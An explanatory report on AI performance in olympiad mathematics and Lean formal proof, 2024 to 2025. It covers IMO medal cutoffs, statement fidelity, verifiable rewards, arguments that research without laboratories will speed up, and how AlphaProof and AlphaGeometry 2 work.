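# AI progress in competition mathematics and formal theorem proving, 2024 to 2025

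## Contest problems, formal proofs and research mathematics

Artificial intelligence for mathematics studies programs that solve mathematical problems and prove theorems. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the first AI program, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Most systems now build on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. In July 2024 a system that wrote machine-checked proofs reached silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and a year later general language models writing proofs in ordinary prose reached gold-medal level.

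### The Olympiad and its medals

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with teams of up to six from more than a hundred countries. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

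Team leaders and coordinators (markers provided by the host) assess each script separately, using a marking scheme approved by the Jury of team leaders, and then meet to agree on the score. Evan Chen, who coordinated one problem, says his group began by solving it, since coordinators write the scheme before they see any scripts. The first draft of the scheme took them nearly a whole day. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that coordinators confer with one another to keep marks consistent across countries.

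IMO medals have no fixed cutoff scores. At most half the contestants receive a medal, unless two thirds of the Jury vote to exceed that limit, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3. The cutoffs below come from the IMO's *Results* page and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
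| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A score of 29 would have won gold in three of these years but silver in 2025, when gold required the equivalent of five complete solutions. The Jury also has some discretion over how many medals to award. According to Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, half the field in 2026 was 333 contestants, but because of tied scores the Jury had to choose between awarding 313 medals and 349. It chose 349. "Gold-medal level" is therefore a claim about one year's paper and field, and two such claims from different years may not describe the same ability.

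### How research differs

Countries must submit solutions with the problems they propose for the IMO. Contestants therefore know that every problem is clearly stated and that somebody has already solved it with school mathematics, in a way that a strong student could find in an afternoon. A researcher working on a conjecture has no such assurance, because the conjecture may be false or its proof may need a theory that nobody has built. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whose comment Willison (2025) reproduced, put the average time per IMO problem at an hour and a half, compared with months or years for high-quality research.

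Contest problems take less time than research problems, but this is the smaller part of the difference between them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a project by eleven mathematicians to test AI on questions from their own research, calls contest questions "an artificial domain". It argues that most of the important work in modern research lies in finding out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can answer it. It gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to develop a new account of how such objects change.

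Even their own test leaves out most of that work. Each of the ten questions had a proof of about five pages or less that the person who posed it already knew, and most came from lemmas (intermediate results) inside larger projects. The questions are closer to research than IMO problems are, but like IMO problems, they are precisely stated and have short solutions.

Research also continues after a proof is found. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists the stages an open problem must go through before the field properly benefits. Someone must solve it, verify the solution and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept the result, which must finally become part of the standard theory. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, while an IMO score relates to the first stage, solving the problem.

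### Answers, natural-language proofs and formal proofs

Reports that an AI system "solved" a problem can refer to any of three tasks. The first problem of the 2025 contest (IMO, 2025) illustrates the difference. In this problem, a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. The task is to find how many sunny lines there can be among n distinct lines that together cover a certain triangular grid of points.

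A program can mark a final answer, such as "0, 1 or 3", by comparing it with the key, which is why so many test sets for language models use questions with short answers. But a correct answer may come from a guess or from a pattern spotted in small cases. The format also excludes much of mathematics. Yang and colleagues point out that nearly all problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a US contest for school students, have numerical answers, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.

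A natural-language proof, the kind IMO contestants write, has to give an arrangement of lines for each of the three values and rule out all the others. A person or another model must judge it, and language models are good at producing steps that look valid but are not. For example, an earlier paper had credited OpenAI's GPT-4 with a correct prose proof of an IMO 2022 problem. In *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024) report that when they wrote a formal proof of the same problem, they found that the prose version lacked a crucial step.

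A formal proof is written in a programming language so that software can check every step. Most systems in this field use Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Formal proofs take more space and work to write than prose proofs. Yousefzadeh and colleagues needed 9 lines of Lean for a problem from the first IMO, in 1959, and 1,310 for one from 1985. Skill does not necessarily carry over between prose and formal proofs. Yousefzadeh and colleagues also tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on 1,329 lemmas from IMO problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Its prose proofs were correct for 75.5% of the lemmas and its Lean proofs for 23.8%. Later systems write Lean far better than o3-mini did.

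### A proof that Lean can check

A prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can be written as follows. Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some integers a and b, so m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice an integer and therefore even.

In Lean the same argument looks like this.

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
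    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to `:= by`, are the statement. The symbol ℤ stands for the integers and ∃ for "there exists", so `hm` is the assumption that m is twice some integer, and `hn` is the same assumption about n. The third line is the conclusion. The remaining lines are tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones until none are left.

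Lean runs the tactics and assembles from them one complete proof expression, which it passes to the kernel, the small core program that decides whether to accept the proof. Yang and colleagues explain that a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore does the same sort of check as a compiler confirming that a function meant to return a number does return one.

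The first `obtain` names the integer a and the equation m = 2a. The kernel confirms that `hm` is an existence claim and that the rest of the argument works for any such a. It does the same for n and b. The last line gives a + b as the required c, and the kernel confirms that a + b is an integer and that what follows proves exactly m + n = 2(a + b). The proof replaces m with 2a, n with 2b and, using the library theorem `mul_add`, 2(a + b) with 2a + 2b. The kernel checks each replacement against the equation that permits it, after which the two sides are identical. If `hb` is deleted from the list, the goal 2a + n = 2a + 2b remains open and Lean rejects the proof.

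Now drop a single "2" from the conclusion.

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens' (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = c :=
  ⟨m + n, rfl⟩
```

This theorem states only that m + n equals some integer. The proof uses m + n itself as that integer, `rfl` proves that m + n equals itself, and the kernel accepts the proof. The proof is valid but has no bearing on even numbers. A mistake in an assumption can do more damage. If `hm` began with ∀ ("for all") instead of ∃, it would make m equal to twice every integer, and so equal to both 0 and 2. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that m + n is even and also a proof that it is odd.

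Both errors have appeared in published work. Yousefzadeh and colleagues examined two proofs showcased in another group's 2024 paper. In one, for a problem from IMO 2009, the Lean statement contained a mistake, and the proof derived a contradiction from it. In the other, for a problem from IMO 2016, the Lean statement said "a solution" instead of "infinitely many solutions".

### Statement fidelity and autoformalization

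Statement fidelity means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem. The kernel cannot check this, because the original problem is not part of its input. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the two, which is much less work than checking a long proof. The documentation of Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* (2025), a collection of IMO problems in Lean, discusses several equivalent ways of writing the same condition, some shorter and some closer to the prose. Problems that ask the solver to "determine" something raise another difficulty, because the Lean theorem has to contain the answer before anyone can prove it. The theorem about sunny lines, for example, has to contain the values 0, 1 and 3, and it matters whether a person or the system put them there. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted his own Lean versions of the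 2025 problems and noted that all five non-geometry problems were of this type. He wanted every team that claimed results from formal statements to use one shared set, so that their results would be comparable.

Natural-language proofs can fail in the same way. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification (2026)*, which tests automatic graders on research-level proofs, adds a separate step to check that a proof addresses the assigned problem.

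Autoformalization is the automatic translation of prose mathematics, either a statement alone or a whole proof, into a formal language. For years the main obstacle was a shortage of texts in matching prose and formal versions. Yang and colleagues report that language models eased the problem, either by generating such pairs or by translating without special training. The kernel can test whether a proof was translated successfully, but for a statement it can confirm only that the Lean is well formed, so an autoformalized problem set may contain errors like the two above.

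### Mathlib

Most formal proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems. Yang and colleagues counted 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems in it in late 2024. According to the blog post *Accelerating mathematics*, however, it lacks hundreds of definitions that present-day mathematics uses, and nobody can state a theorem in Lean until its terms are defined. Mathlib also makes it harder to judge how much credit a computer deserves for a proof. In *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard shows a Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes, in which the decisive command searches Mathlib and finds a proof that a human had put there.

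### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at problems and adjusting it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A verifiable reward is a score that software can compute, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the key or if the kernel accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. This allows training on problems that have no written solution. However, answer matching rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, and a proof that exploits a faulty statement still scores 1. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Natural-language proofs have no such score, so training on them requires a reliable judge.

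### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computing a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training. The system can use it for a longer chain of reasoning, for many separate attempts, or to repair a failed one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts bring the chance to about 63%. A formal checker lets the system recognise a successful attempt, but a system writing proofs in prose must judge which attempt is correct and may choose wrongly. In the o3-mini test, 6.0% of the Lean proofs passed at the first try, rising to 23.8% after up to ten rounds in which the model received Lean's error messages and tried again. A score therefore means little without the number of tries or the amount of computing allowed per problem, and that information is often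 missing. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing the AI entries had used or whether people had helped.

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so if capable AI is going to compress decades of research into years, the effect should appear there early. Have the gains on contests and formal proofs increased the rate of new, accepted results across mathematics?

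## Why research without laboratories is expected to speed up most

The reason to expect a speedup is the compression argument, according to which AI that could do researchers' thinking would make decades of discoveries in a few years, except where slow physical work delayed them.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI will probably compress the next century of progress in the same way.

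Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Once AI does as much as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades, total effort grows at the AI rate. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows only fivefold a year from that point, which still multiplies it by about ten million over a decade.

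The next step turns effort into progress, using a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β reflects how progress gets harder as technology advances, because people find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following work on the whole economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, advancing ten times faster requires an immediate increase in effort by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, to make up for duplication. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, because new ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the two factors shows that a century of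 progress in a decade needs roughly 600 times the research effort. The conservative scenario provides ten million times the effort, enough for more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

The model so far includes only thinking. Research also needs equipment and physical labour, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. A second version of the model gives thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%. If physical inputs do not grow, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 3.7 times larger and its later growth about 43% faster. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that the requirement could be ten times larger, and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

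That conclusion depends heavily on the form of the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which extra researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Under this formula, ten million times the effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. This is still more than a tenfold increase, but not by much, and each further tenfold rise in effort adds only about 2.6 percentage points. The formula also leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They accept that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions.

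### Asymmetric acceleration

If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can speed up while people still think, talk and learn at their old pace and institutions keep their old timetables. People then effectively have less time, which they compare to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

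This passage is about political decisions, but mathematicians who have to read and judge new proofs face the same problem. If proofs arrive ten times as fast and mathematicians read no faster, either a backlog builds up or people start accepting proofs they have not read.

They also expect progress to accelerate most in fields where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy particle physics.

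They also cite mathematics in reply to the objection that the need for experiments will slow progress in every field. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and similar fields moved fast enough. This is a weak reply if the question is about technology. Their model tracks total factor productivity, which is economic output per unit of labour and capital, and a theorem raises productivity only when somebody finds a use for it. They concede in another footnote that the averaging argument does not apply neatly to productivity, since a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

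### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made a related argument about biology five months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks how much faster science would go. Economists use the term "marginal returns" for what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as such an input and identifying which other inputs run short when intelligence is plentiful.

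He lists five such limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow, people take time to answer messages, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may also be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, take time to satisfy or change. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip.

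Amodei expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, partly because he thinks many major discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because researchers must repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically".

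Mathematics can be deduced logically, so this reason for stopping at tenfold does not apply to it. Most of the other limits also matter less. A mathematician who wants data can often compute more examples, although some computations will remain infeasible on any hardware. Other people are still a limit, because mathematicians have to understand a proof and agree that it is correct, and Amodei says that anything involving communication with people moves at the speed of the outside world.

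Amodei also expects the limits to loosen with time, for instance as AI helps biologists learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals. Some readers think he still overstates the limits. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be avoided.

### The bottleneck formula

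Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. The same arithmetic can illustrate the compression argument. Suppose experiments take a share e of the time a research project needs, checking by humans takes a share h, and thinking takes the rest. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and changes nothing else, then

speed-up = 1 / (e + h + (1 − e − h)/s)

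The table applies the formula to three imaginary fields. The values of e and h are assumptions, and the last column gives the limit as thinking becomes infinitely fast.

| Field | e | h | s = 10 | s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory science | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics with human checking | 0 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Mathematics without human checking | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

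In the laboratory field, almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in thinking speed. In mathematics with human checking, a hundredfold improvement makes projects about nine times faster, and checking then takes up 92% of the remaining time. The speed-up is very sensitive to h, the share of the original time spent on checking. At s = 100, it falls to 3.3 if h is 30% and rises to 50 if h is 1%. Proof assistants such as Lean matter to the compression argument because they can cut the time people spend on checking, although they don't reduce the time other mathematicians need to understand the result.

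The formula describes a single project whose stages happen one after another. A field can also run many projects at once, and a laboratory science with enough money could build more laboratories. The limit for mathematics is harder to raise this way. If mathematicians now spend a tenth of their time checking results, and AI frees them to spend all of it checking, they can check ten times as many, the same limit as in the table.

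In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, generalizes Amdahl's law to let a research team reallocate its budget. He treats research as a large set of tasks whose outputs combine through a kind of average. In the case closest to Amdahl's law, this is the harmonic mean, in which the smallest values dominate. If a third of the budget goes to machines and those machines become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. In Jones's model, the team spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which raises the speed-up to 2.25. The gains become large only when AI also takes over most of what people do. With infinitely capable AI doing a quarter of current human tasks, progress is at most 4 times faster, and with AI doing 90% of them, at most 225 times faster.

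Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields in which the median field is close to the harmonic mean. These estimates are only indirect evidence about AI because they come from differences between people on research teams, not between machines. He also gives an example from economics, his own discipline. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Jones says that thinking makes up nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics and software design, so a superintelligent system could multiply progress there enormously. He expects modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

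### Capability gain and field output

People who say that AI will transform mathematics first often conflate two predictions. One is that capability gain (a rise in what AI systems can do on mathematical tasks) will soon let AI do mathematicians' thinking. The other is that field output (the rate at which mathematics as a whole gains new, accepted results) will rise quickly once AI can do that thinking.

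The compression argument assumes that AI will have the necessary capability, and supports only the prediction about field output. Amodei explicitly sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that AI will match human researchers, citing trends in computing and test scores. On one set of graduate-level science questions, for example, AI scores rose from near chance to above expert level in 18 months. That evidence doesn't depend on whether a field has laboratories.

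An Olympiad medal shows a gain in capability, which makes the premise of the compression argument more plausible but does not test its conclusion. Similarly, a year of flat output in the field would count against the argument only if AI could already do most of a mathematician's thinking that year and its results had had time to be checked and published.

A system could also excel at proofs and still leave most of the work to people. Suppose a mathematician spends half of their research time finding proofs and the other half choosing questions, framing definitions, reading and writing. A system that sped up only the search for proofs, by a factor of a hundred, would roughly double the speed of a project. Under Jones's assumptions, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks before progress can become ten times faster, however good it is at the tasks it performs.

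### Cheap checking as the source of fast capability gains

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) offers an explanation for AI's rapid improvement at mathematics that does not depend on the absence of laboratories. Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI safety research, points to the verifiable rewards in mathematics, which make a model's attempts easy to score during training. In other domains where attempts are easy to score automatically, such as board games and video games, researchers needed relatively little effort to produce AI that plays better than any human.

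Problems that people have written and solved can improve a system only up to a point, because reaching superhuman ability requires grading solutions that no person could have produced. Hilton thinks two more things, with enough computing power, would probably be sufficient. The first is a way to automatically generate problems that cover the mathematics people care about and increase in difficulty gradually enough for a model to learn step by step. The second is reliable translation from prose into formal language, so that a model cannot earn rewards with arguments that merely look right. He thinks current methods could achieve both, but that progress might stall for a time before they do.

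Hilton forecast that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI might be vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse than them at most office jobs. By "vastly better" he means able to prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, any statement that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research itself. About a year later, in the post *The future of human mathematics*, he wrote that he seemed, if anything, to have underestimated the pace.

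One reply disputes the need for formal proof. The commenter guessed that the gold-medal systems of 2025 had learned from AI judges that could check prose proofs fairly reliably, and saw no strong reason the judges could not improve along with the models they marked. Human mathematicians have mostly become better at proving things this way. If the commenter is right, the method should also work for other tasks that are fairly easy to check without formal proof, including much of software engineering, and mathematics would have a smaller lead over other fields. Hilton agreed that formal proof had probably not driven the 2025 results, but thought that known answers and reference solutions had still been important, and these run out once a system goes beyond what people can solve. He also expects AI judges to be easier to fool than human ones.

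Another commenter, reporting conversations with mathematicians, said that the scarce resource in their field is new ideas about what to prove. A proof checker can't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, which is a serious problem for any forecast of the field's output. Easy checking explains why AI should become good at proving given statements, but the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof consider that the smaller part of research. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl build a similar limit into their model of research by treating human judgment as indispensable for tasks such as inferring a likely explanation from incomplete evidence. They assume this rather than show it, and a better AI system could make it false.

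Hilton's account and the compression argument both imply that mathematics should be among the fields that speed up most, so rapid progress there cannot show which of them is right. Fields with only one of the two advantages are more informative. Philosophy needs no laboratory, but no program can mark a philosophical argument. If what matters is not needing experiments, philosophy should speed up along with mathematics once AI is capable, whereas on Hilton's account AI should be slow to become good at it. Experiments in structural biology are slow, but decades of them have produced a large store of known protein shapes that can serve as an answer key. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system trained on such data, has predicted more than 200 million structures. That success fits Hilton's account better than an account based on laboratories alone.

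Hilton predicts that other fields will lag behind mathematics by an amount that depends on how hard their work is to check. Coding should stay close to mathematics where tests can score it. Tasks such as running a small business should trail by perhaps two to five years or more, because useful feedback on them is slow and expensive to collect.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Another objection, which applies even if AI does become capable, is that past growth in the number of researchers has not sped up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers in the world rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the US think tank the Economic Innovation Group, raises this record against Amodei's vision of a "country of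 geniuses" and adds that new ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this effect with the exponent β and answer that AI effort will grow much faster than ideas get harder. Their figures describe the whole economy, though, and theorems may become harder to find at a different rate from improvements in productivity. If the objection holds for mathematics, AI should produce a burst of results on problems that were just out of reach, and then the rate should fall again. Jones also distinguishes an immediate gain from a smaller lasting one. Hilton expects the results to be patchy in any case, since open problems probably range from slightly too hard for today's mathematicians to impossible. The objection is even stronger for laboratory sciences, because harder ideas there often require bigger machines as well as more thought.

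However, some of the difficulty may come from the limits of human learning. In earlier research, Jones described a "burden of knowledge", in which each researcher masters a shrinking share of what humanity knows and so specialises more narrowly. A system that has learned many specialities could combine results that no single person knows all of. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that is only five years old. This advantage would matter most for problems that need tools from distant fields, and less for those that need a concept nobody has thought of yet.

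### Why mathematics is an upper bound for technology

A mathematical result is finished once mathematicians have accepted a correct proof, and nobody has to manufacture it, test it on patients or license it. A new drug also begins as an idea, but chemists then have to make the molecule, and doctors have to give it to people and wait for the results. Amodei notes that the mRNA Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, far faster than usual, and thinks that about two months would have been possible. Even in his optimistic picture, a new drug takes around a year from start to finish, however quickly an AI thought of it.

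If thinking speeds up equally in every field and human checking takes up the same share of the work, any field with experiments must therefore speed up less than mathematics. In practice, the gains in thinking are unlikely to be equal. If Hilton is right, AI will think less well in fields where the work is harder to check, which would widen the gap. Faster mathematics may also do little for the other sciences. Hilton expects the largest effects outside the formal sciences to be in cryptography, programming languages and software verification, and argues that most experimental sciences are not held back by a lack of theorems. Another commenter suggested that some industries may build and test prototypes only because mathematical analysis is too expensive, in which case cheap proofs could change how they work. The commenter could not name such an industry.

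A tenfold rise in mathematical output would therefore not show how much faster medicine or materials science could go. If output did not rise even when AI could do most of the thinking, that would be more informative, because slow experiments could not explain it.

The bound applies to technologies that people must build and test in the physical world, and software may be an exception. Engineers can test a program automatically and use it without a wider community having to understand it, so the share of human checking could be lower than in mathematics and the speed-up larger.

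## Formal proof search at silver-medal level in the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems mostly by attempting proofs and having Lean check them. It is a good example of the training on checkable work that Hilton credits for AI's progress in mathematics. Google DeepMind ran it on the 2024 IMO problems alongside a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below gold. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* more than a year later.

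### From prose problems to Lean statements

A system that learns by trying needs a large supply of problems, and people have written few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate about one million prose problems into Lean. This produced 80 million Lean statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). The number is so much larger partly because the translator wrote each problem in many different ways, according to Lean user Jason Rute's summary of a talk by David Silver, one of the project's leaders. Rute posted the summary on the Lean community's chat server, in a discussion opened by Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team (Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*).

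Translating problems accurately matters much less in training than in a contest. The system can still practise on a mistranslated problem, and if the mistake has made the statement false, it can practise by disproving it. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Hubert and colleagues list a "disprove rate" of 50%.

### Proof steps as moves in a game

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In Lean, the set of goals still to prove takes the place of the board position, and tactics take the place of moves.

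A neural network with 3 billion parameters, small for a language model, takes the current goal as input and outputs a policy and a value. The policy suggests tactics, six at a time, and the value estimates how far the goal is from being proved. Student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, *Alphaproof and the IMO*, show a reward of −1 for each step, so a goal that needs three more tactics should have a value of about −3.

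The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof builds a tree of possibilities with the theorem at the root. Each round of the search, called a simulation, follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a goal it has not yet explored. The network then suggests tactics for that goal, Lean runs them, and the search passes the new value estimate back up the tree. AlphaZero's rule for choosing a move a at position s is to take the one with the highest

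score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger for moves that have gone well so far, and the second is larger for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. AlphaProof uses a rule of the same family with its own constants.

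Unlike a move in a board game, a single tactic in a proof can split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step. *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a set of notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes a special kind of node for these splits. The node takes its value from the hardest remaining part, because the whole proof fails if any part can't be proved.

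### Learning from proofs that pass the checker

The network first trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments). It then learned by imitation from 300,000 pairs taken from Mathlib, each consisting of a goal and the tactic applied to it. Reinforcement learning followed. AlphaProof picked a statement, searched for a proof or a disproof, and passed what it found to Lean. When Lean accepted a proof, its steps became training data, which made the network more likely to suggest such tactics and better at estimating how much of a proof remained. This strengthened later searches, so AlphaProof could settle harder statements.

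This loop stalls if the statements are all too hard or all too easy. A scheduler that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker decides which statements to try and how long to search. Each statement starts with a budget of 250 simulations, which grows by 17% after each failure until it reaches a cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. The matchmaker gives "interesting" statements full weight, undecided ones a tenth of that and fully proved ones a thousandth, so little computing goes into problems the system has already mastered.

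The resulting proofs do not look like human ones. Floris van Doorn, another participant in Wieser's discussion, found that the solution to Problem 2 of the 2024 contest starts with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and that the substance of the proof is all in the base case. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, thought the odd style suggested that AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero playing against Lean than to Gemini reading human proofs. If so, the skill came mainly from search and feedback. The style also makes the proofs harder to understand, and the Lean experts on the project had to add the explanatory comments in the published versions.

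### Training on variants of one hard problem

When the trained network and its search can't solve a problem even after many attempts, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates millions of variants of the problem and repeats the training loop on them, so that the network becomes specialised in closely related problems. If the problem concerns all real numbers α, a variant might consider only α between 0 and 1, or assume something extra about α. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and what the network learns from them may help it solve the original.

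Test-time reinforcement learning is a use of test-time compute meant to raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, whereas making more independent attempts leaves p unchanged. Hubert and colleagues measured its effect on formal-imo, the collection of past IMO problems in Lean. They measured compute in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
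|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The computing budget in the last row is 360,000 times that in the first. The increase raises the success rate by 28 percentage points in algebra but only 9 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days adds 3 to 5 points in each subject. With the largest budget, the system solved 66.7% of the number theory problems but 38.9% of the linear algebra problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

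These compute budgets are for the test sets. Hubert and colleagues describe the contest run as "multi-day computation". Using 500 TPU-days on a problem within three days would take about 167 chips, but this only illustrates the scale and is not a figure for the IMO run.

### AlphaGeometry 2

Olympiad geometry proofs often depend on an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. AlphaGeometry 2 uses a language model to propose such additions and a symbolic engine to deduce their consequences. It works in a specialised geometry language instead of Lean. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) that the engine starts from the given facts and applies a fixed set of rules until it can deduce nothing new. If the goal is among the deduced facts, the problem is solved. Otherwise the language model adds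 a point and the engine runs again.

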